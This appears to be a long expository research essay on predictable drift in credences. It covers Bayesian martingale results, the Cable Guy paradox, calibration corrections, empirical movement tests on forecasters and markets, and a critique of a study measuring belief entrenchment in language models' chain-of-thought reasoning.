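The teacher can use the record to find errors that nobody understands, but the result depends on how the teacher sorts the answers. Suppose the student is right 90% of the time, and the teacher divides 500 answers into fifty groups of ten by features such as time of day or the size of the numbers. By chance alone, three or four groups on average would have at most seven right answers. Each would look like a drift of at least 0.2, and the teacher could show that it wasn't real only by collecting new answers.

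What an observer can predict also depends on how much of the reasoner's thinking the observer can see. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) asks whether an observer could tell real outcomes from ones generated using a predictor's probabilities, and distinguishes four levels of access to the predictor. Suppose each of a student's answers has an 80% chance of being right, but the student gives half of them a credence of 1 and the rest 0.6. At the first level, the observer sees only which answers are right and finds nothing wrong, because 80% are right and the average credence is 0.8. At the second, the observer also sees the credence for each answer, and can predict that the higher ones will fall by 0.2 on average and the lower ones will rise by 0.2. At the third, the observer can also ask what probability the predictor would give in any other case, and at the fourth, the observer can read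 the predictor's code.

### Drift for someone who knows the answer

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in a claim and is about to do a calculation that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Its credence will move to 0.8 or 0.2. The expected new credence depends on what the predictor knows.

| Predictor | Chance of 0.8 | Chance of 0.2 | Expected credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
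| Someone who knows the claim is true | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Someone who knows the claim is false | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove that every Bayesian's credence in a true claim rises on average. If the present credence is p, Bayes' theorem implies that when the claim is true, a later credence of q is q/p times as likely as the reasoner now thinks it is. In the example, p is 0.5, so 0.8 is 1.6 times as likely and 0.2 is only 0.4 times as likely. The expected rise if the claim is true is therefore the variance of the later credence divided by p, here 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. It is zero only if the reasoner will learn nothing relevant. None of the colleagues Hart and Rinott asked knew that the average had to rise, although the result was already in the literature.

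So this kind of drift is a sign that the thinking is useful. Random choices inside the reasoner wouldn't remove the drift either. A fast machine could average over them and still calculate that credences in true claims tend to rise.

An observer who knows more than just that a claim is true may expect the reasoner's belief in it to fall. In Hart and Rinott's example, the claim is true in the second and third of three equally likely cases. A signal comes out positive with probability 3/8 in the first case, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The reasoner initially gives the claim a probability of 2/3, and moves to 10/13 after a positive signal or 6/11 after a negative one. An observer who knows only that the claim is true expects this probability to rise, to about 0.685 on average, but one who knows that the third case holds expects it to fall slightly, to about 0.657.

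### Judging a series of forecasts in hindsight

People who look back at old forecasts usually know how things turned out, so they see the drift that an observer who knew the outcome in advance would have seen. Suppose the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and does two independent calculations, each right 80% of the time. If both favour the claim, the reasoner's credence rises to 0.8 and then to 0.94. This happens for 64% of true claims, but for only 34% of all claims if half of them are true. A critic who reviews only the true claims will mostly see credence rise after each calculation, and may say that the reasoner should have known sooner, even though it made no mistake.

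A sluggish reasoner might move only to 0.65 or 0.35 after the first calculation. Its credences in true claims also rise, so a critic who looks only at true claims can't easily tell it from the good reasoner. The critic should instead group the claims by the credence the reasoner had at the time. Of the claims the good reasoner put at 0.8, 80% are true, but so are 80% of those the sluggish reasoner put at 0.65, so its credence in those claims still had to rise by 0.15 on average. Someone with a record of similar cases could have predicted that rise without knowing any of the answers.

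A deadline can make a reasonable series of credences fall steadily. Suppose a program is searching for a proof, with the same small chance of success in every minute, and your credence that it will succeed within ten hours is 0.5. There is a 71% chance that it finds nothing in the first five hours, in which case your credence should fall gradually to 0.29 over that time. Otherwise it finds a proof and your credence jumps to 1. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.5.

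Overconfident people also look better in hindsight than they should. If a group gives a probability of 0.8 to each of many separate claims and 80% turn out true, someone who always says 0.95 will see the group move toward their view four times out of five. Their average squared error is higher than the group's, at 0.18 compared with 0.16, even though they may seem to have been ahead of everyone else.

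### The Cable Guy paradox

The philosopher Alan Hájek found a case in which you are certain to change your mind in a known direction. A cable guy will come to your house between 8 am and 4 pm, and every moment is equally likely. Before 8, you have credence 0.5 that he will come in the morning. But he won't come at exactly 8, so you are sure to spend some time, however short, still waiting and thinking the afternoon more likely. Before 8, bets on the morning and the afternoon are equally good, even though knowing that you will come to favor the afternoon seems to be a reason to bet on it already.

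Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, calculate the expected credence for each time of day. At 10 am, for example, there is a 1/4 chance that he has come, which makes your credence in "morning" 1. Otherwise two hours of the morning and four of the afternoon remain, and your credence is 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. More generally, if a fraction r of the morning has passed, the average is

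r/2 × 1 + (1 − r/2) × (1 − r)/(2 − r) = 1/2

The martingale property therefore holds at every time you fix in advance. You are sure to favour the afternoon at some time, but you can't say beforehand when. Only someone who knew his arrival time could reliably pick a moment just before it.

Kierland and colleagues think it matters more that you can't name a credence you are sure to reach. Suppose you decide to wait until your credence in "morning" falls to 0.49. That takes a little over nine minutes, and there is about a 2% chance that he arrives first and your credence jumps to 1. Your average credence when you stop is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.49, which is again 0.5.

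In *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue*, Rowbottom and Baumann (2008) reverse the order of the evidence. You are away all day, and the next morning a clock runs backwards from 4 pm to 8 am and rings when it reaches the time the cable guy came. You are now certain to favour the morning bet at some point. The order in which you learn things doesn't affect when he came, so foreseeing that you will change your mind is no reason to prefer either bet.

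Calculation can produce almost the same effect. Suppose exactly one of a million numbers solves an equation, and you test them one at a time. You will almost certainly come to favour the upper half at some point if you start with the smallest number, or the lower half if you start with the largest. In both cases, your expected credence in each half after any fixed number of tests is still 0.5.

### Which predictions count against the reasoner

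All five views allow a reasoner to be predictable to a machine that simulates it or to someone who knows the answer, but they disagree about less powerful predictors.

If a computation is one more observation, or if Goldstein's condition holds, the relevant drift is the one that the reasoner's own credences imply. This excludes drift from thinking that the reasoner has good reason to distrust. The teacher's record therefore matters once the student knows about it.

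A logical inductor also has to withstand efficient strategies that nobody has thought of, including ones that learn from a record like the teacher's, but it only has to do so in the long run. A heuristic estimator may ignore the teacher's record unless the record is one of its arguments.

Dorst doesn't fault a reasoner even when it can predict how its own beliefs will change, as long as the change can be expected to improve them. *Updating for Externalists* discusses a kind of predictability that should worry someone with this view. Salow argues that if reasoners who can't always tell what their evidence is update by Bayes' rule, they can design experiments that are certain to raise their credence in a claim as high as they like, whether or not it is true. The paper denies that running such experiments is rational inquiry.

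A single word search by Haley isn't like this, because her credence falls when there is no word. Her series of a thousand searches is much closer, since it almost always leaves her nearly certain of a claim that is true only about half the time.

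## Whether a foreseen change should be made at once

A reasoner that has seen a record of its own drift can predict the drift as well as an outside observer can, and must decide how to respond. Suppose a forecaster has notes on several hundred claims that they first gave a credence of 0.7. After they thought about each for an hour, with no new data, their credence averaged 0.8. They now give a similar claim 0.7. Moving to 0.8 immediately would remove the expected change, but whether the move would be right depends on how many of the earlier claims were true.

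| Share of claims that were true | Early credence (0.7) | Later credence (0.8 on average) | Best starting credence now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.2 too low | 0.1 too low | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.1 too low | right on average | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.05 too low | 0.05 too high | 0.75 |
| 70% | right | 0.1 too high | 0.7 |

The drift is the same in every row, so it can't show which credence is at fault.

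Even in the last row, the hour of thought may be useful. Suppose half of the later credences were 0.95 and half were 0.65, and that 75% of the claims in the higher group and 65% of those in the lower group were true. Thinking would then have helped separate the likelier claims from the less likely ones. The forecaster should still spend the hour thinking, but treat a later credence of 0.95 as 0.75.

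### Correcting from a record

Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, gives a general rule for such corrections. Write PR(q | P(q) = n) for the objective probability that a claim q is true when the reasoner's credence in it is n. If the reasoner learns that this probability is z, its new credence should be

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, by which your credence in a claim should match your estimate of its objective probability. In Roush's example, a witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. Under the rule, the witness should become less sure, and an underconfident person should become more sure. A mathematical claim could not have turned out otherwise, so its objective probability has to be a frequency among similar claims.

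A forecaster who accepts this rule can't put off the correction. Suppose they are 99% sure both that their credence in a claim is 0.7 and that 80% of such claims are true. Suppose also that their credence in the claim, conditional on both, is 0.8. By the law of total probability, their credence in the claim must already be between 0.792 and 0.802, so a credence of 0.7 is inconsistent with their other credences.

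The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite a 1982 result by A. P. Dawid that a finite record of poor calibration, however bad, must not lead a coherent forecaster to revise its forecasts. Such an ideal forecaster has nothing to correct, because its credences already take its past results into account. A bounded forecaster that has never counted its past results can't give that reason for leaving its forecasts unchanged.

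The forecaster must also base the record on something other than their own later opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who judges whether his diagnoses were correct by how confident he is in them, and so builds up an excellent record. Similarly, if the forecaster marks a claim as true whenever an hour's thought makes them confident of it, they will count the early credence as the mistaken one even when the later one is wrong.

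Sometimes the cause of the drift shows which credence is wrong. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* discusses a forecasting website whose crowd forecast combines old and new predictions. Suppose ten people predict 40%, and then, after some news, two new people predict 10% each day. A simple average falls to 35% on the first day, 31% on the second and 29% on the third. Anyone who sees why it is falling should go straight to about 10%. (The site's actual formula gives less weight to old predictions, but not enough to remove the problem.) A reader's comment on *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* gives another example where the earlier credence is wrong. People plan projects as if nothing will go wrong, although they would say, if asked, that something probably will. Whatever the setback turns out to be, it will lengthen their estimate, so they should lengthen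 it now.

### Carlsmith's later fear

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a foreseen change with no such record, in the credence that AI systems with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote, will be "scary smart". This person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if they actually met such a model, a gut reaction would raise their estimate to 50%. Their expected later credence is therefore 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

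Such a person might agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them in that case, but when the time comes they will value it at $50.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a 2021 report, he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. He realised he expected to be much more worried than that once he faced such AI, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

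Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later fear is a judgement call. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith tends to trust his later self about AI, because that self will have seen more. He adds that he should defer to that self just as much if it turns out to be less afraid.

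Carlsmith argues partly that his gut feelings have been slow to adjust before. When researchers put 25 artificial agents in a simulated village in 2023, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have been very confident that he would see something like it. He thinks the earlier feeling was mistaken. But he would have reacted the same way if his gut feelings overreact to vivid demonstrations, so the example shows that the two feelings are inconsistent without showing which is wrong. His argument that the later self will have more information is stronger.

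Some predictable rises need no correction, as in the search for small factors. In Carlsmith's example, your credence that a waterfall will kill you will probably rise from 8% to 10% as your boat goes on, but it will fall to 0 if you pass a sign saying there is no waterfall. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) makes the same point about public forecasts that move steadily from 10% to 9% to 8%. The forecaster with the notes has better evidence of a fault, because their average includes the claims on which their confidence fell as well as those on which it rose.

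If the expected change in your credence is zero, that also limits how likely a large rise can be. If you thought your credence had more than a 1/x chance of becoming x times as large, your expected later credence would exceed your present one. Someone whose credence is 1% should therefore think it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

Carlsmith warns against keeping a new estimate low to satisfy this limit. In an invented dialogue, someone has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later change it to one in 10⁴⁰. The limit implies that they should have given such a large rise at most a one in ten billion chance, but they had hardly thought about the first number. When an earlier estimate was simply bad, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and adopting the better one.

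### What a correction is worth

Once a record exists, using it to correct a credence takes almost no time, but compiling it may take more effort than the correction is worth. Suppose 80% of the claims to which the forecaster gives 0.7 are true. For each new claim given 0.7, someone offers the forecaster a ticket that pays 100 if the claim is true, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without the correction, the forecaster wrongly refuses tickets priced between 70 and 80. This happens one time in ten and loses an average profit of 5 each time, so the error costs 0.5 per claim on average.

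If the error were only 0.02, they would meet such a price one time in fifty and miss an average profit of 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.02 per claim. If compiling the record takes effort worth 20, the savings cover that effort after 40 claims when the error is 0.1, but only after 1,000 when it is 0.02. A reasoner may therefore be sensible to ignore a small drift in a question it rarely faces.

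Finding out whether the early or the later credence is wrong usually takes more data than finding the drift. If the changes from early to later credence have a standard deviation of 0.15, twenty claims are enough to show that an average rise of 0.1 is probably real. But if 15 of those twenty claims were true, that result is about equally likely whether the long-run share of true claims is 70% or 80%. Even with a hundred claims, choosing whichever figure is closer to the observed share would give the wrong answer about one time in ten. A forecaster can therefore know about the drift long before knowing whether to correct it.

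Deciding whether to investigate also takes effort. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), which extends decision theory to account for the effort of computation, notes that calculating the probabilities needed for such decisions "itself involves computation". At some point, a bounded reasoner must act on a rough guess about whether more analysis is worthwhile.

A reasoner can make a foreseen change in a credence at once, but not a foreseen improvement in an answer. If you know that another hour's work would raise the chance that your answer is right from 0.7 to 0.8, you still don't know what the better answer is. Continuing is worthwhile only if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the extra work. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) studies whether to continue in the case of language models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning About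 Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013) describes the same trade-off for a medical program, where delay eventually harms the patient more than extra precision helps.

Stopping early can leave a predictable error. When Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, they often start from 212°F, the figure at sea level, and then adjust downwards, usually by too little. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that when thinking takes time, it may be best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards its starting value. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, use a model of this kind to explain ten experimental findings about such estimates.

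Suppose an estimate starts 50 degrees too high and each round of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. After five rounds it is still 16.4 degrees too high, and a sixth would remove only 3.3 degrees. If a round costs as much as 3.5 degrees of error, the person should stop. But someone who knew that each round removes a fifth could multiply the adjustment they have made, 33.6 degrees, by about 1.49 and get the full 50. So the cost of thinking justifies leaving out the sixth round, but it justifies leaving the bias only if the person doesn't know how large it is or can't easily correct it. (The multiplication would also magnify any random errors in the adjustment by about half.)

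### When repeated correction settles

Roush argues that a forecaster who has corrected a credence from 0.7 to 0.8 should not correct it again using their record for claims they first put at 0.8. Suppose 87% of those claims were true. Moving to 0.87, then looking up the record for 0.87, and so on, would be a mistake, because the 87% comes from claims that first looked 80% likely and this one first looked 70% likely. The relevant figure is how often claims are true when the forecaster starts at 0.7 and corrects to 0.8. If the original record was a good guide, that figure is 80% and no further correction is needed.

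Each further correction requires data on a narrower group of cases. The forecaster may have hundreds of claims that began at 0.7 but only a few that they have corrected to 0.8. Roush suspects that people often run out of relevant evidence after the first correction, and says that those who keep second-guessing themselves fail to notice this.

Drift causes a further complication, because an hour's thought may lead to a different place when it begins from a different credence. Suppose the average later credence is

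0.8 + k × (starting credence − 0.7)

If k is 0, thinking leads to 0.8 wherever it starts, so a forecaster who moves to 0.8 will expect no further change. If k is 1, thinking always adds 0.1, and a forecaster who keeps moving to their expected later credence will approach certainty. If k is 0.5, they will move to 0.8, then 0.85, then 0.875, and approach 0.9, where they would expect no further change.

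But if 80% of the claims are true, the forecaster who settles at 0.9 is overconfident by 0.1, even though they satisfy Goldstein's condition. They should stop at 0.8, expect an hour's thought to raise their credence to 0.85 on average, and subtract the extra 0.05 afterwards. If nobody has ever proved or disproved a similar conjecture, they have no such figure to use in deciding where to stop.

### Whether past questions resemble this one

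An average can hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose half of the forecaster's past claims were about geometry, where further thinking raised a credence of 0.7 to 0.9, and half were about number theory, where it stayed at 0.7. If the later credences were accurate, using the overall average would put a new claim at 0.8, which is too low for geometry and too high for number theory. Splitting the record by subject helps only if each part contains enough claims to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

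The claims with known answers may also be unrepresentative. A mathematician can check old credences only against conjectures that somebody has proved or refuted, and these were probably easier on average than those still open. The mathematician's record on them may therefore be a good guide for a lemma that will soon be settled but a poor guide for the twin prime conjecture.

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* warns against judging one's reasoning by a broad category instead of by its details. People who are dreaming often feel sure that they are awake, so feeling sure is a poor guide. But when Demski is awake, he can look around and think carefully about the question, which he can't do properly in a dream. Ignoring that check because dreamers are often wrong would make him less accurate when awake and wouldn't help him when asleep. Similarly, someone who badly wants 8 + 8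 to be 12 can still do the sum, because a wish can't easily distort simple arithmetic.

The *Epistemic Self-Doubt* entry discusses an example in which correcting one's confidence from a track record seems unfair. Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On one simple rule, each should now be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. This seems acceptable if neither can check their reasoning any further. If they can go through the argument again, the result may tell them much more about this case than the 60% figure does.

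### When moving the credence changes the truth

A person's credence can affect whether a claim is true. Suppose a student studies less the more confident she is of passing an exam, so that her chance of passing is 0.9 − 0.4c when her credence is c. At a credence of 0.7, the chance is 0.62. If she moves to 0.62, the chance becomes 0.652, and further corrections settle at about 0.643, where the credence and the chance agree. The corrections settle because each change in credence makes a smaller change in the chance.

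The rule that a reasoner should make a foreseen change at once fails for the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.8". If the credence is 0.7, the sentence is true, so the reasoner should apparently move to 1. But that makes the sentence false, so the reasoner should move to 0, which makes the sentence true again. Every credence leads to another correction, because the truth of the sentence changes abruptly at 0.8.

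Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor doesn't swing back and forth like this. Their theorem, Paradox Resistance, covers a sequence of sentences χₙ, each of which is true exactly when the inductor's credence in it on day n is below p. As n grows, the credence in χₙ on day n tends to p.

When p = 0.8, a share in χₙ pays 1 if its own market price on day n is below 0.80. Traders would buy the share if the price were clearly below 0.80, pushing it up, and sell if it were clearly above, pushing it down. Since their orders must change continuously with the price, they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.80. The price therefore settles so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on.

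The price must also look about 80% likely to be below 0.8. Traders would profit by buying if that seemed more likely, and by selling if it seemed less likely. After day n, anyone who can calculate the price precisely enough can tell whether χₙ was true, and the inductor's credence can move to 1 or 0. The inductor can foresee this large change, but the average of its possible later credences is still about 0.8, so it has no reason to change its credence on day n.

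The inductor is also right not to defer to its later self when it supposes an exact later credence in the sentence that violated Reflection, "tomorrow my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If that credence will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor's present credence on that supposition is close to 0. The later self may be reasoning well, but it can't tell exactly which side of 0.5 its credence is on. If the inductor supposes only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell which side either, and its present credence on that supposition is about 0.5.

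## What measurements of people and language models show

Researchers have measured how credences change in people, betting markets and language models, often without comparing those credences with the right answers. Comparing the average early credence with the average later one, as the forecaster with the notes did, can miss a predictable drift. Suppose a person moves from 0.7 to 0.8 on half the questions and from 0.3 to 0.2 on the other half. The average stays at 0.5, although anyone who sees a starting credence can predict the change. Two tests can catch such a drift.

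### The regression test

A researcher records the starting credence b and the later change Δb for many claims, then fits a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

If the expected change is zero at every starting credence, the slope β₁ is zero apart from chance. For the person above, the change goes from −0.1 at a credence of 0.3 to +0.1 at 0.7, so the slope is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Gaps between high and low credences tend to grow when the slope is positive and shrink when it is negative. The slope does not measure a drift that is the same for every claim. If every credence rises by 0.1, the slope is zero and the rise appears only in β₀.

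### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how far a credence travels with how much surer the reasoner becomes. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the credence p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. If the credences have the martingale property, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single change from p to q, the derivation takes two lines:

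(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

E[(2p − 1)(p − q) | p] = (2p − 1)(p − E[q | p]) = 0

The first line is algebra. In the second line, the reasoner already knows p, so only q is uncertain, and the martingale property makes the expected value of q equal to p. For a longer history, we add up the steps.

The search for small factors gives an easy check. The credence rises from 0.1 to 0.125 with probability 0.8 and falls to 0 with probability 0.2, so the expected movement is 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0025. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.09 to 0.0875.

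Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer changes their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 exceed that, with a total movement of 6 × 0.6² = 2.16. But a single history can't show that someone changes their beliefs too little, because a Bayesian's credence in a universal law can rise from 0.5 almost to 1 in tiny steps that add up to very little movement.

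The two tests are closely related. If the starting credences average 0.5, the average excess movement in one step equals −2 × β₁ × the variance of the starting credences, so a positive slope means too little movement and a negative slope means too much. The movement test can't detect anything at a starting credence of exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is zero there. A person who always goes from 0.5 to 0.75 passes it, since the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625. Its advantage is its power to detect some common biases. In simulations with 100 histories, it detected a moderate overreaction to evidence 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the best test of whether past changes predict the next one.

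### What people do with news

Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to forecasts of geopolitical events that another team had collected from 2011 to 2014. That team recruited volunteers through scientific societies, research centres and alumni lists, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The volunteers chose which events to assign probabilities to and updated their forecasts when they liked. Augenblick and Rabin ran the same test on a baseball website's play-by-play estimates of each team's chance of winning, and on prices from the betting exchange Betfair.

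| Source | Credences | Events | Movement as a share of the fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters | 593,218 | 291 | 120% |
| Baseball algorithm | 926,083 | 11,753 | 93% |
| Betfair prices | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 105% |

The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than expected under the martingale property. The excess seems to be a stable personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

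Careless reporting can also produce excess movement. If each reported credence contains an independent error with variance σ², the errors add an average of 2σ² to the movement from each change and leave the average fall in uncertainty unchanged. For such errors to explain the whole 20%, their standard deviation would have to be about 0.13 for a forecaster whose real credence was 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin find that implausibly large. They add that random jumps in a person's actual credence are a fault in the person and shouldn't count as measurement error.

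*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most daily news about a distant political event is weak evidence, which could explain the volunteers' excess.

*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports a much larger figure from applying the movement test to wage expectations in a nationally representative American survey. Average movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and the paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the rule covers repeated beliefs about one fixed quantity, so the result is reliable only to the extent that people were estimating the same quantity in successive answers.

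In all of these studies, people were responding to new information. Dorst's word searches come closer to testing the effect of thinking alone, because the string of letters didn't change while participants looked at it.

### What a failed test implies about updating

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that someone can fail one of these tests and still be updating by Bayes' rule. Molavi imagines an observer with unusually good data. A large group of people all start with the same known credence, and the observer sees exactly how their later credences are distributed but doesn't know what evidence they had expected to get.

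Molavi proves that a Bayesian explanation exists exactly when, for some constant k, the average later probability of every event is at most k times its starting probability. Such a constant always exists for a yes-or-no claim with a starting credence strictly between 0 and 1, so any pattern of later credences in such a claim is consistent with Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8. They may each have expected a 62.5% chance of evidence that would take them to 0.8 and a 37.5% chance of evidence that would refute the claim. Their expected final belief was then 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5, so they expected no net change. They all updated correctly on the evidence they saw, and their only mistake was underestimating how likely they were to see it.

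If people update correctly and have correct beliefs about how likely each piece of evidence is, their average later credence must equal their starting one. A failed test could therefore result from at least two causes, bad updating or wrong expectations about the evidence, and the credences alone don't show which. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the results cast doubt on whether anyone can test Bayesian updating in many settings.

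This weakens the charge of irrationality more than it weakens the case for correcting the credences. The group that moved from 0.5 to 0.8 would do better next time by learning from its record, whichever cause produced the shift. But a reasoner facing an unfamiliar kind of calculation may have had no way to know how often it would fail. In that case, a predictable drift is not evidence that it handled the results badly.

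### Language models that reason without new data

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the regression test to language models. It calls the slope β₁ the Martingale Score and a positive slope "belief entrenchment", a tendency to move further in the direction one already leaned.

The researchers tested six models in three domains: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The models forecast events, using questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. They judged contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to change it. Acting as a conference official, they also decided whether to accept a research paper based on its abstract and reviews.

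Each model either wrote out its reasoning step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of itself. In some runs, He and colleagues gave the model no special instructions. In others, they told it to be critical of its prior opinion or to argue only for its existing belief. The model received no new information while reasoning, so any change in its beliefs came from its own text.

A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the steps and assigned a probability after each one, since the model didn't state its own credences. The score therefore measures the average slope from one step to the next.

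With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.103 on contested opinions and about 0.057 in paper review. He and colleagues give 0.086 for paper review, but that is the average of the absolute values of the scores in their results.

A slope of 0.037 has a small effect in a single step. If one claim starts at 0.8 and another at 0.2, the gap of 0.6 grows by about 0.02. Over ten steps with the same slope, the gap would grow to about 0.86, so a long chain of reasoning could turn moderate leanings into near certainty.

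Debate gave mixed results. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. Exposing a model to opposing arguments may therefore remove most of the effect in forecasting, though the debate scores were also less precise. In paper review, all 18 debate scores were positive and averaged about 0.14, higher than with chain of thought.

Developers have since replaced all six models with newer ones. DeepSeek R1 is probably the best guide to later systems, because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models. The averages that He and colleagues report may not carry over to current models because, as they acknowledge, they didn't study this kind of reasoning systematically.

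### What else could produce a positive score

He and colleagues treat the score as a measure of irrationality, citing Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. Molavi's theorem supports this only for reasoners with correct beliefs about the evidence they will get. Good thinking can also produce a large positive score.

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.7 in some claims and 0.3 in an equal number of others, and that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true. The model then thinks and finds the right answer every time. Its average credence rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second, so the changes differ by 0.4 across a difference of 0.4 in starting credence. The slope is +1, about ten times the average that He and colleagues found on contested opinions, and it arises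 only because the starting credences were too cautious.

Overconfident starting credences have the opposite effect. If the model starts at 0.9 on claims that are true 70% of the time and at 0.1 on claims that are true 30% of the time, perfect thinking gives a slope of −0.5. The two faults can cancel, so a model that starts out overconfident and then reasons in a one-sided way could have a slope of zero.

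Telling these cases apart requires the right answers, which He and colleagues had for forecasting. In their forecasting results, settings with scores further from 0 had larger average squared errors. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question gets an error of 0.25. With chain of thought, the error was slightly below 0.25 at a score of 0 and above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. Cautious starting credences and good thinking would not produce this pattern. In the example with a slope of +1, thinking reduces the error from 0.13 to 0.

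The forecasting results fit better with later credences being overconfident. If a model's starting credences carry no information about which claims are true, moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the average squared error from 0.26 to 0.29. But He and colleagues also found that beliefs moved slightly more towards the truth than away from it, so part of the drift may have been real learning. Their evidence comes from comparing settings, which doesn't establish what happened within any one of them. Contested opinions, which had the highest average score with chain of thought, have no right answers to check against.

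### Errors in reading the credences

Noise biases the score in the opposite direction. Suppose the true starting credences have a variance of 0.04 and never change, but the judge misreads each one by an independent random amount with variance 0.01. A starting credence that the judge read too high will, on average, look lower at the next reading. The slope is then −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2, although there was no drift.

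Independent noise can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and it may have hidden much larger ones. With the same variances, a real slope of 0.3 would be measured as (0.3 × 0.04 − 0.01) / 0.05 = 0.04. The judges did make errors of some kind. Other judge models' credences correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and two human readers' correlated with them at 0.88 and 0.72 on a small sample.

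The judge's errors were probably not independent, however, because it received all the steps at once and filled in all the credences together. It was told to base each credence only on the current and earlier steps, but that may be hard for a reader who has already seen the conclusion. Suppose the judge's reading of each credence includes a fifth of the change that comes next. If the real credences have a variance of 0.04, the real changes have a variance of 0.01 and there is no real drift, the slope comes out at about +0.04, which is as large as the average score in forecasting. Showing the judge one more step at a time, in separate requests, would remove the problem.

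It is also unclear whose credences these are. The judge is told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". If a model writes five arguments for a view it already held firmly, a reader's confidence may grow with each argument while the writer's stays the same. The slope would then measure how persuasive the text is, which matters to people who read it but is not the same as a reasoner changing its mind. He and colleagues are open about measuring expressed belief. Agreement between judges shows that readers react alike, but it doesn't show whether the writer's credence changed.

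One result suggests that the score doesn't always track entrenchment. Instructing a model to argue only for an existing belief should raise the score, and in forecasting it did so for five of the six models. In paper review, the same instruction produced all three negative chain-of-thought scores. Perhaps the text was so one-sided from the first step that the judge started near 0 or 1, where a credence can hardly move except back toward the middle. If so, the regression would score the most entrenched reasoning as open-minded.

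### Newer models that receive new data

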